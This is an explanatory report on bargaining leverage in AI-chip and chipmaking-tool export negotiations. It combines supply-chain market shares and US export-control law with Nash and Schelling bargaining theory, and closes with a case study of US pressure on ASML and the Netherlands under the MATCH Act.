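# Bargaining leverage in negotiations over AI chip exports and compute supply

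## How bargaining leverage works, and who controls the supply of AI chips

AI chips are processors that do the enormous amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence systems. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of them. Few firms can make them, the United States government restricts who may buy them, and demand has exceeded supply for several years, so governments and companies now bargain over access to them, much as they have long done with oil. They also bargain over the machines, memory and minerals needed to make the chips, and over computing power that one firm rents to another. These talks involve both trade and security. A Gulf state may offer investment in return for chips, the United States may press an ally to stop selling chipmaking tools to China, and China may withhold a metal until another country lifts a restriction.

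Leverage in these negotiations is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more if the talks failed. It depends on each side's alternatives to a deal, which for AI chips are mostly determined by who makes what and how soon anyone else could make it. The Netherlands, for example, has more leverage than its economy alone would give it, because every leading chip factory needs a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

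### Who makes what

Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most AI developers use. AMD is its main rival on the open market, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. A customer in a dispute with Nvidia could probably switch to another designer in a year or two, and would spend much of that time rewriting software built around Nvidia's programming tools. The customer would still depend on the same manufacturer, which makes chips for all four companies.

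That manufacturer is TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry (a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs). Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) gives TSMC 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. The Taipei research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5% a quarter earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects only 44% for the year, but uses a much wider definition of the industry. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, and TSMC's share of AI chips alone is almost certainly higher.

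Replacing TSMC would be slow. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. A newcomer should expect to take at least five years. Intel and Samsung already make advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, two quarters before TSMC's first was due. Samsung's problem is yield, the fraction of chips on each wafer that work, which Counterpoint Research calls the key to winning advanced orders. Capacity is also short for the step after chip production, in which TSMC mounts each processor beside its memory using a packaging method called CoWoS.

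High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so buyers can shift much of their buying among the three within about a year. A fourth supplier is harder to find. China's CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the whole market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, over the same year, but it does not appear in the HBM table.

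Chipmakers in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography scanners, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML shipped its first trial machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. A newcomer might therefore need about a decade to develop a competing machine, or perhaps less if it can copy designs and hire ASML's former engineers.

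China's strength lies in refining. It produces nearly all the world's new gallium and about nine-tenths of its refined rare earths, though neither these nor germanium are especially scarce in the ground. Other countries could build refineries, which are far simpler than chip factories, in perhaps two to five years. Few investors outside China have wanted to, because Chinese producers can undercut a new refinery as soon as it opens.

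Cloud capacity is computing power that a company rents out over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn roughly three-fifths of the revenue in this market. A builder can finish a new data centre in one to three years, but only if they can get the chips and electricity. Renters use chips without owning or receiving them, which export lawyers call remote access.

The replacement times here are rough estimates from past projects, and shortages lengthen all of them. Counterpoint Research reported that demand for advanced manufacturing and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, and Lapedus wrote in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* that the HBM makers also appeared to have sold out for 2026. A supplier with other buyers waiting loses little when one walks away.

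### Dependence and hubs

In a 1945 book, the German-born economist Albert Hirschman explained how foreign trade gives countries political power, using Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe as his main case. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up a fiftieth of the neighbour's imports. Both gain from the trade, but ending it would cause a crisis in the small country and only inconvenience the large one, so the small country will concede a lot to keep it going. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a supply effect, in which trade strengthens a country directly by letting it stockpile what it needs and shift its purchases towards reliable partners. According to an essay on interest.co.nz, countries are doing the same today by pushing for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and stockpiling rare earths.

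Decades later, in *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his younger self for treating dependence as if it would last. He argued that a dependent country thinks about its dependence all the time while the dominant country is occupied with other matters, so the weaker side may work harder to escape the relationship than the stronger side does to maintain it. China's spending on its own chip industry since 2018 fits that description well.

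Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied networks. They observe that economic networks tend to grow lopsided. New participants connect to whoever already has many connections, because that is where the customers, know-how and low costs are, and eventually most traffic runs through a few hubs that nobody planned as instruments of power. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They distinguish this from market power, which comes from having a large economy that others want to sell to, and from the bilateral dependence that interested Hirschman. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the concept in bargaining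 terms, as using a position in a network to gain an advantage over others.

To use its authority over a hub as leverage, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms there. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could make the hub, a Belgian cooperative called SWIFT, hand over data and cut off whole countries. On the internet, Washington could collect information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to drop another country from the network.

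Chips fit the theory, except that several of the most important hubs are outside American territory, in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. An older view, which Farrell and Newman attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, holds that lopsided networks even out as competitors fill the gaps. Market figures partly support both views. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, making that market more concentrated, while the leader in HBM lost 14 percentage points of market share in a single year. Minerals fit neither account well. Farrell and Newman expected commodities with many suppliers to escape these dynamics, but refined gallium is a commodity with effectively one supplier.

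### The American legal tools

Washington influences the hubs through export law, which the Commerce Department administers. The basic instrument is the export licence, government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or place. Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set the threshold at 4,800, low enough to cover the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. A year later the department broadened the rule, and American vendors had to either apply for a licence or sell a weaker chip, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

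Export licences are useful in bargaining because officials can grant them, delay them or charge for them. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. Three months later it let sales resume, and it then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue.

American export rules depend on a chip's destination as much as on its capability. They sort countries into groups, and the same chip may be exported freely to a close ally, need a licence for another country and face near-certain refusal for a third. China is in a group of countries under American arms embargoes. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to more groups of countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A firm with a Chinese parent company needs a licence even if its data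 centre is outside China.

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019. The obvious ways to evade the list are to buy under another name or to have an approved buyer pass the chips on. Moving chips on from an approved buyer to a forbidden one is called diversion, and it is why American officials ask third countries (states other than the United States and China whose territory, firms or purchases are at issue) for inspections and customer records. Renting raises a different problem, because export law developed around shipments and a company that rents chips over a network receives none.

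The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It can therefore reach a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes in Taiwan and sells to a Chinese customer, which none of the measures above would. Since almost every advanced factory uses some American machines or design software, almost every advanced chip falls under the rule. When the Commerce Department applied a version of it to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. The rule is enforceable because a foundry that ignored it could lose its own access to American tools. It also irritates allies because it applies American law to foreign firms, as American sanctions on Iran did in 2018. Those sanctions hit firms with no presence in the United States, and the French finance minister objected that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet", a remark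 that Farrell and Newman quote on their first page.

Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, fall under a separate body of law from export controls. Their leverage comes from the size of the American market, so they most affect countries that sell a lot to it. Taiwan and South Korea both do, and both have chip hubs, so American officials can use tariffs to press them on matters that export licences cannot cover.

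### How two parties divide a gain

All these instruments change what a country or firm would have without a deal. The standard method for calculating how much that affects a negotiation comes from the mathematician John Nash. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), explains the method and its later refinements.

Take two parties, A and B, who can share a gain worth S if they agree. Each also has a disagreement payoff, which is what it has while talks are stalled or after they fail; call these dA and dB. Both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. If A gets x, B gets S − x. Nash's solution is the x that makes the product of the two parties' improvements over disagreement as large as possible:

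(x − dA) × (S − x − dB)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (S + dA − dB)/2, so each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains.

Suppose S is 100 and the disagreement payoffs are dA = 20 and dB = 10. The remainder is 70, and each side gets half of it on top of its disagreement payoff, so A gets 55 and B gets 45. If B finds a new source of income that raises its disagreement payoff to 30, the remainder shrinks to 50, and A gets 45 and B gets 55. B's share rises by 10, half the increase in its disagreement payoff, even though B never uses that fallback. If the two disagreement payoffs added up to more than 100, no split could give both sides as much as they would get without a deal.

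A shortage gives suppliers so much leverage because it improves their alternatives to a deal. A memory maker whose HBM contract is in dispute can go on selling ordinary DRAM, and S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected SK Hynix's average DRAM price to rise 265% in 2026. The HBM customer has no comparable alternative. Because bargaining divides all the gains from a deal at once, including through the price, a seller that has used its leverage to get a high price can't use the same leverage to win a political demand. A government that wants a concession from Nvidia's customers is therefore limited to what those customers still gain after paying Nvidia.

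The right values for dA and dB depend on what pushes the parties to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two versions of a game in which the parties take turns making offers. If the pressure comes from the risk that talks collapse, dA and dB are what each party would have after the collapse. If it comes from delay, they are what each receives while talks continue, such as the income of a firm and its workers during a strike. Patience also matters when the pressure comes from delay. If A discounts the future at 5% a month and B at 10%, and neither has any income during the talks, A gets two-thirds of the gain. A laboratory that needs computing power this year is an impatient buyer in this sense.

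A threat is a statement that you will impose a cost if the other side does not agree. A promise is a statement that you will confer a benefit if it does, and the benefit can be simply that you don't carry out the threat. Go back to the first case (20 and 10) and let A threaten something that would cost B 20 and A itself 5. B believes it with probability q. On average B's disagreement payoff drops to 10 − 20q and A's to 20 − 5q, and A's share becomes

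(100 + 20 − 5q − 10 + 20q)/2 = 55 + 7.5q

A gets 62.5 if B fully believes the threat and 58 if B gives it a two-in-five chance of being carried out. If B dismisses the threat, A gains nothing from it. If carrying it out would hurt A more than B, for example by 30 to 20, then A does worse the more seriously B takes it. So in this model a threat helps the sender only if the target believes it and would suffer more from it than the sender would.

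In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) disagreed with the part about suffering more. He observed in a footnote that a driver with a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and that the threat may well succeed if the other driver believes it. The two results differ because the formula assumes that both parties know how much the threatened damage would hurt each of them and keep bargaining under the threat, while Schelling's driver has stopped bargaining and the other driver can only yield or refuse. Suppose A demands that B give up a further amount c and will otherwise do the 20 of damage. B yields whenever c is less than 20q, an inequality that does not include A's own losses.

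The sender's own losses still matter through q, because a threat that would badly hurt the sender is harder to believe. This seems the better way to think about export controls, since a ban means lost sales for American chipmakers. These losses don't automatically cancel a threat, but they are the first thing the target looks at when deciding whether to take it seriously.

### Rival offers

So far, B's alternative has been something it benefits from during the talks. Often, though, the alternative is a deal with someone else that B can take only by leaving, which economists call an outside option. Binmore and colleagues showed why the value of an outside option should not be used as dB.

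In the first case, where B expects 45, a rival's offer of a deal worth 30 would not change the split. B would lose 15 by taking it, and A knows this, so B's threat to leave is not credible and A still gets 55. By contrast, being able to earn 30 during a deadlock raised B's share to 55. The rival's offer matters only if it is worth more than 45. If it is worth 60, A has to match it and keeps 40. A would match offers up to 80, because beyond that A does better with its own fallback of 20.

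There is some experimental support for this outside-option principle. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested their prediction against the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the disagreement payoff, and found that their prediction performed well. The principle depends on the rules of the game, however, because it assumes that a party hears a last offer before it leaves. If a party can instead attach "take it or I'm gone" to its own proposal, as in a quick telephone market, the model allows some outcomes in which the other side believes the ultimatum and some in which it doesn't. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues also call it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

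The principle matters here because much chip diplomacy consists of partner-courting, which means seeking or displaying ties with an alternative supplier, buyer or ally to change the terms of a negotiation. A government that receives a Huawei delegation a week before talks in Washington is displaying an outside option. If Huawei's chips are clearly worse than what Washington is prepared to license, the visit should change nothing. If the government has already installed Huawei chips and its companies use them, it has raised its disagreement payoff, and even a mediocre chip improves its terms. Real negotiators, unlike those in the model, don't know each other's payoffs, so a visit may persuade Washington that the alternative is better than it had thought.

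### Getting the other side to believe you

Credibility, the q of the example, is how likely the other side thinks you are to carry out a threat or a promise. Schelling studied the hard case, a threat that the sender would rather not carry out once it has failed. He argued that the sender must give up some of its own freedom in advance, where the other side can see it. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the buyer. A negotiator whose superiors have forbidden a concession has the same advantage, provided the other side knows of the order and can't reach the superiors.

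Schelling noted that such devices can fail. The seller might find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. If a threat's limits are vague, both sides may be tempted to agree that nobody has crossed them. He recommended dividing a large threat into small ones. In his example, nobody believes a foreign aid donor who threatens to end a whole programme, but a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable, and the first few cuts teach the recipient to expect the next. Export licences suit this method because an agency can hold back one shipment at a time. But they do little to limit a government's freedom to back down, since an official who refuses a licence can grant it days later. A negotiator cannot lift a ban that a legislature has written into law, which can help or hurt.

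A believable threat can still fail because, as Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the target also needs assurance that it can avoid the harm by complying. In the notation above, let r be B's estimate of the probability that it will suffer the 20 of damage even if it gives in. Then B yields only if c is less than 20 × (q − r). With q at 0.8 and r at 0.5, A can get a concession worth at most 6, against 16 if B trusted A completely. The steps that make a threat more convincing also tend to make the assurance less convincing, a problem that *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the assurance dilemma. A government that has spent years building the means to cut another country off from chips has made its threats very believable, but it has also given the target a reason to think that the cut is coming anyway, and to spend its money on substitutes instead of concessions.

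*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make themselves believed. A leader can tie his hands by ensuring that he will suffer later if he backs down, for example by making a public vow that voters would punish him for breaking. Or he can sink costs by spending money now that he won't get back whatever happens, for example on moving troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war because they may have to follow through. Fearon called it a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffs in the model doesn't seem to hold in every real case, and statistical records of sanctions threats include many that were never carried out.

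Part of the answer may be that real signals seldom come in pure form. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noted that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning if war comes. When he included both features in one model, bluffing became possible again. Public money for a domestic chip factory is similar, because the government pays up front and also gets a factory that raises its disagreement payoff for years. It might well want the factory even if it never intended to cut off trade, so the other side can't treat the spending as proof that it would.

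## The Netherlands and Japan: US pressure on makers of chip tools

For eight years the United States has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking tools to China, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to writing the demand into law. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, and Nikon sells a few lithography machines. Three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make much of the remaining equipment. A Chinese factory that can't buy an American etching machine may be able to buy a Japanese one, so if the United States acts alone, it mostly hurts its own toolmakers.

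### The EUV machine that ASML never shipped

Besides extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, ASML sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use light of a longer wavelength and print less finely. The best DUV scanners, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by shining the light through a film of water. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

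In 2018 a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and the Dutch government licensed the export. The Trump administration wanted to stop the sale but had no legal means to, because American export law then covered a foreign machine bound for China only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's machine fell below that threshold. So Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment and pointed out that ASML's machines could not work without American components. The licence expired in mid-2019, the Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

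Washington won this concession in private, without publishing a rule. The request was also small, since the machine cost about $150 million, roughly 1% of ASML's sales that year, and ASML had other customers waiting for EUV scanners.

### The alignment of 2023

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American toolmakers from supplying Chinese factories that could make advanced chips, and forbade American citizens to help those factories. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, but neither ASML nor Tokyo Electron had to stop selling to them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as the usual American pattern, in which Washington tightened its own controls first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up.

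President Biden received the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers in January 2023, and officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington at the end of that month. They published no text, which allowed each government to present its new rules as its own decision. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules, and both kept the right to judge each application separately, whereas the United States applied a presumption of denial.

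The delay benefited ASML and its Chinese customers. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Some of that was ordinary demand for the cheap chips used in cars and appliances, but buyers who expect a ban also have a reason to buy early. The Dutch side was earning good income while talks continued, so it had little reason to finish them quickly.

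In October 2023 Washington went further by itself, claiming authority over two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. ASML then needed American permission to ship these Dutch machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own rules to the same two models, and in return it regained control over their licensing. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an essay in a partisan newsletter, treats this as proof that flexible pressure works.

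### The exemption of December 2024

In mid-2024, American officials told allies they were considering a much broader use of the foreign direct product rule. ASML's shares fell by about a tenth on the day this became public.

The Commerce Department published the new rule on 2 December 2024. It required American licenses for foreign-made tools bound for a list of Chinese factories, even when the tools contained only a trace of American technology. It exempted 33 countries whose controls Washington considered comparable to its own, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Toolmakers shipping from those last four countries therefore needed American permission.

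The exemption was both a threat and a promise, because a country that kept its controls would go on licensing its own exports, while one that loosened them could lose its place on the list. Both were easy to believe because each was already happening to somebody. The target of a convincing threat often doubts that compliance will spare it, but the exemption reduced that doubt because Dutch officials could see their country named in the rule.

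The two governments mainly gained control over their own decisions. They could approve a sale that American officials would have refused, and ASML and Tokyo Electron did not have to answer to two licensing authorities. In exchange, the governments gave up sales of their best DUV-era equipment to China's most advanced factories, accepted some risk of Chinese retaliation, and lost much of their freedom to relax the rules later. The bargain was tolerable for ASML, which said the December rule would not change its 2025 sales forecast. The exemption's weakness was that the Commerce Department had granted it by regulation and could withdraw it the same way.

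### The case for going further

Many members of Congress concluded that the alignment still let too much equipment reach China. ASML kept selling older immersion machines there and maintaining the ones it had already sold. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. According to an estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Chinese factories have at least 340 of them, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's Ascend processors, China's main domestic AI chips.

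This is why FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, refers to an "allied gap". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, also argues that the Dutch are harming themselves, telling a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. The bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances MATCH Act* that America and its allies must "move in lockstep".

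The security argument is strong for machines that make AI processors and weaker for the rest. China uses the same kind of scanner to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The Hindustan Times article gives industry estimates that only about 40% of the advanced chips made with repeated DUV exposure work, compared with the usual 80%. It also quotes an analyst who thinks Chinese firms can't shrink their circuits further with their current tools. If he is right, more machines would still let China make more AI chips, but not better ones.

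Opponents predict that a ban would speed up the rise of Chinese toolmakers, whose share of equipment sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But that growth happened while ASML was still selling freely to most Chinese factories, so it isn't evidence that not imposing a ban would stop their rise.

### The MATCH Act, step by step

Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill with Democratic and Republican colleagues. The U.S. Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026) sets a timetable that starts on the day the bill becomes law.

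The Commerce and State Departments must begin talks with allied toolmaking countries immediately. Within 60 days they must give Congress a list of the tools and factories that the law covers. The list must include every immersion DUV machine and every factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Within 90 days the departments must brief Congress on the talks and on "positive incentives" that might persuade allies.

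By the main deadline, at 150 days, an ally must have adopted a policy of refusing licences for the listed tools anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned factories. It must also bar its firms from supplying the listed Chinese factories or servicing the equipment inside them. The two departments then certify either that the ally has done all this, or that it has not, that diplomatic efforts are exhausted and that further delay would materially undermine American security. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls and the defence and energy secretaries agree.

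After that, the Commerce Department must extend American jurisdiction to the tools of each ally that has not complied, either directly or by restricting the components that go into them. It must also require licences for servicing and refuse to grant them. The bill covers any foreign product with more than zero American content, and even products containing chips presumably made with American technology, so a single chip could be enough to bring a tool under American jurisdiction. In 2019 the threshold was a quarter American content, which left Pompeo with only persuasion.

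The department may lift the restrictions if the ally later adopts matching controls. If the ally then weakens its controls, the department must restore the restrictions within 60 days of finding out.

The House text differs on several points. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the Foreign Affairs Committee considered in April, moved the deadline to 240 days. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding similar wording to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

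| | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Account of talks with allies | 90 days | 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Servicing | licence, with a policy of refusal | licence |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

The House version is slower but in some ways stricter. The restrictions follow unless officials certify that every ally has complied, so officials don't have to certify that diplomacy has failed. The bill also forbids them to use the extension to accept allied rules weaker than American ones, or to damage American companies' technological lead. The last condition suggests that the sponsors care about American toolmakers' position as well as China's chips.

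The House committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X. The House passed its defence bill in July on a mainly party-line vote while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The MATCH Act gained support in November because of press reports unrelated to Dutch policy, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China.

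In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to put the measure into the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that his was the last approval the leaders needed. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision, so that toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. Congress had yet to publish or pass the final text, and the White House could still lobby for changes, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the president signs it around 20 December, allies will have until about mid-August 2027 under the House's 240-day deadline, or mid-May under the Senate's 150-day one.

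### What ASML stands to lose

Press reports disagree about how much ASML depends on China. Zhang, writing in the *Epoch Times*, puts China's share of ASML's 2025 net sales at 29.1%, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts it at 33% of €32.7 billion. The two reports are probably using different breakdowns. ASML publishes one for all its sales and another for machines alone, and China's share is higher in the second because so many of its purchases are new machines.

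ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, reports a forecast of €44 to €45 billion for the whole company. That would put sales to China at about €9 billion, down slightly from roughly €9.5 billion in 2025. China's share is shrinking mainly because sales elsewhere are growing fast.

The cost to ASML of a servicing ban is harder to estimate. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. In October the same outlet put the company's service revenue in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, about 3% of sales. These figures are consistent only if Dassen's include lost sales of new machines to Chinese customers. That is plausible, since few factories would spend tens of millions of euros on a scanner that nobody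 is allowed to repair.

Servicing also matters more than new sales to the Chinese side. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields at Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But the Hindustan Times article warns that if ASML had to leave, a Chinese lithography company could hire its local staff and take the machines apart. The decision to replace a servicing ban with a licence requirement could therefore matter a great deal, depending on how officials treat the applications. The House text is unclear on this. It asks allies only for a licence requirement on servicing, but requires officials to report each year that they review those licences under the same presumption of refusal as tool sales.

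ASML could replace part of the lost business. According to the aktiencheck.de article, the company expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, so other customers might take the delivery slots that China would have used. But the AI boom has raised demand most for EUV scanners, and ASML can't simply switch production slots for older machines to EUV.

### Dutch and European replies

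The Dutch objection is mainly about jurisdiction. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". In a June letter to parliament, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the government shared its partners' security concerns but wanted to judge each export licence separately rather than adopt a general policy of refusal. The Dutch have some reason to see the bill as breaking a bargain, since they tightened their controls in 2019, 2023 and 2024, each time at American urging. The House text lists "removing existing license exemptions" for allied countries as one way to bring them under American rules.

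The Dutch have also appealed directly to the administration, bypassing the bill's sponsors. After European trade ministers spoke to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, Sjoerdsma said that the administration could choose not to implement the law, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In the same week, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other. But Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which summarises reporting by Politico, adds that he privately asked ministers to be discreet, for fear of angering Washington.

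In Beijing on 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that he was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. The Dutch and Chinese governments reaffirmed their talks on export controls, and their joint declaration did not mention the bill. The visit gave the Dutch little new leverage, because China can buy ASML's machines but can't supply the American parts inside them, and Congress already knew how much ASML earned in China. It makes more sense as an attempt to limit Chinese retaliation than as an attempt to court a partner. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures in April, and new Chinese regulations allow the authorities to freeze the assets of foreign companies that carry out what Beijing considers improper foreign laws. Berendsen also criticised China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, which suggests that he didn't want to appear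 to be siding with China.

France's trade minister said the EU would respond if European companies suffered. One option is the blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws named in its annex, gives no effect in the EU to court judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. To use it here, the EU would have to add the American measures to the annex.

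The EU's blocking statute has a mixed record. The EU adopted it in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and also brought a trade complaint. A 1998 settlement with the Clinton administration eased the dispute. When the EU updated the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. ASML is even more exposed than they were. Its light sources come from Cymer, a subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington could stop those shipments without fining anyone in Europe. If the EU used the statute, ASML would face penalties in Europe for obeying American law and lose components for disobeying it. Most of the harm would fall on the company the EU was trying to protect, so the threat is not very credible.

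Another European complaint is that Washington was asking the Dutch to give up sales while American firms sold AI chips to China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (January 2026) reported that the administration would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. That arrangement makes it hard for Washington to argue that older chipmaking machines are too dangerous to sell, and it suggests to the Dutch that the US might trade away its objections.

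By December the complaint had weakened somewhat. Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although Eastland reports that it still earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the quarter to October. The same defence bill would also bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would hurt American toolmakers too, since Applied Materials earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does.

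### Does a deadline in law make the threat more credible?

When the Europeans complained, the White House was in almost the same position as Schelling's negotiator whose superiors have forbidden a concession. It replied that the bill was Congress's initiative and that the administration had not wanted it, according to a senior European official quoted by Digi24. When Politico asked Ricketts whether he would amend the bill to protect European industry, he refused. European governments had hoped for months that Trump's more relaxed attitude to chip exports would stop the bill, and an industry representative said they had reacted too late.

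Even so, Congress depends on the executive to write and enforce the regulations it orders. In 2024 it passed a law to force the sale or closure of the video app TikTok in the United States, and Trump put off enforcing it for about a year while he arranged a deal. The Senate version of the MATCH Act gives reluctant officials some discretion, because the restrictions apply only after they certify that diplomacy has failed. The act also allows one extension. An earlier American law on Cuba gave presidents more discretion by letting them suspend its most contentious part every six months, which they did for over twenty years.

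ASML can't rely on leniency the way a government might, because a later administration could prosecute violations that this one ignored. The House version would also require the Commerce Department to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, explaining their legal obligations and the penalties. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to obey even if the Dutch government told it there was nothing to fear.

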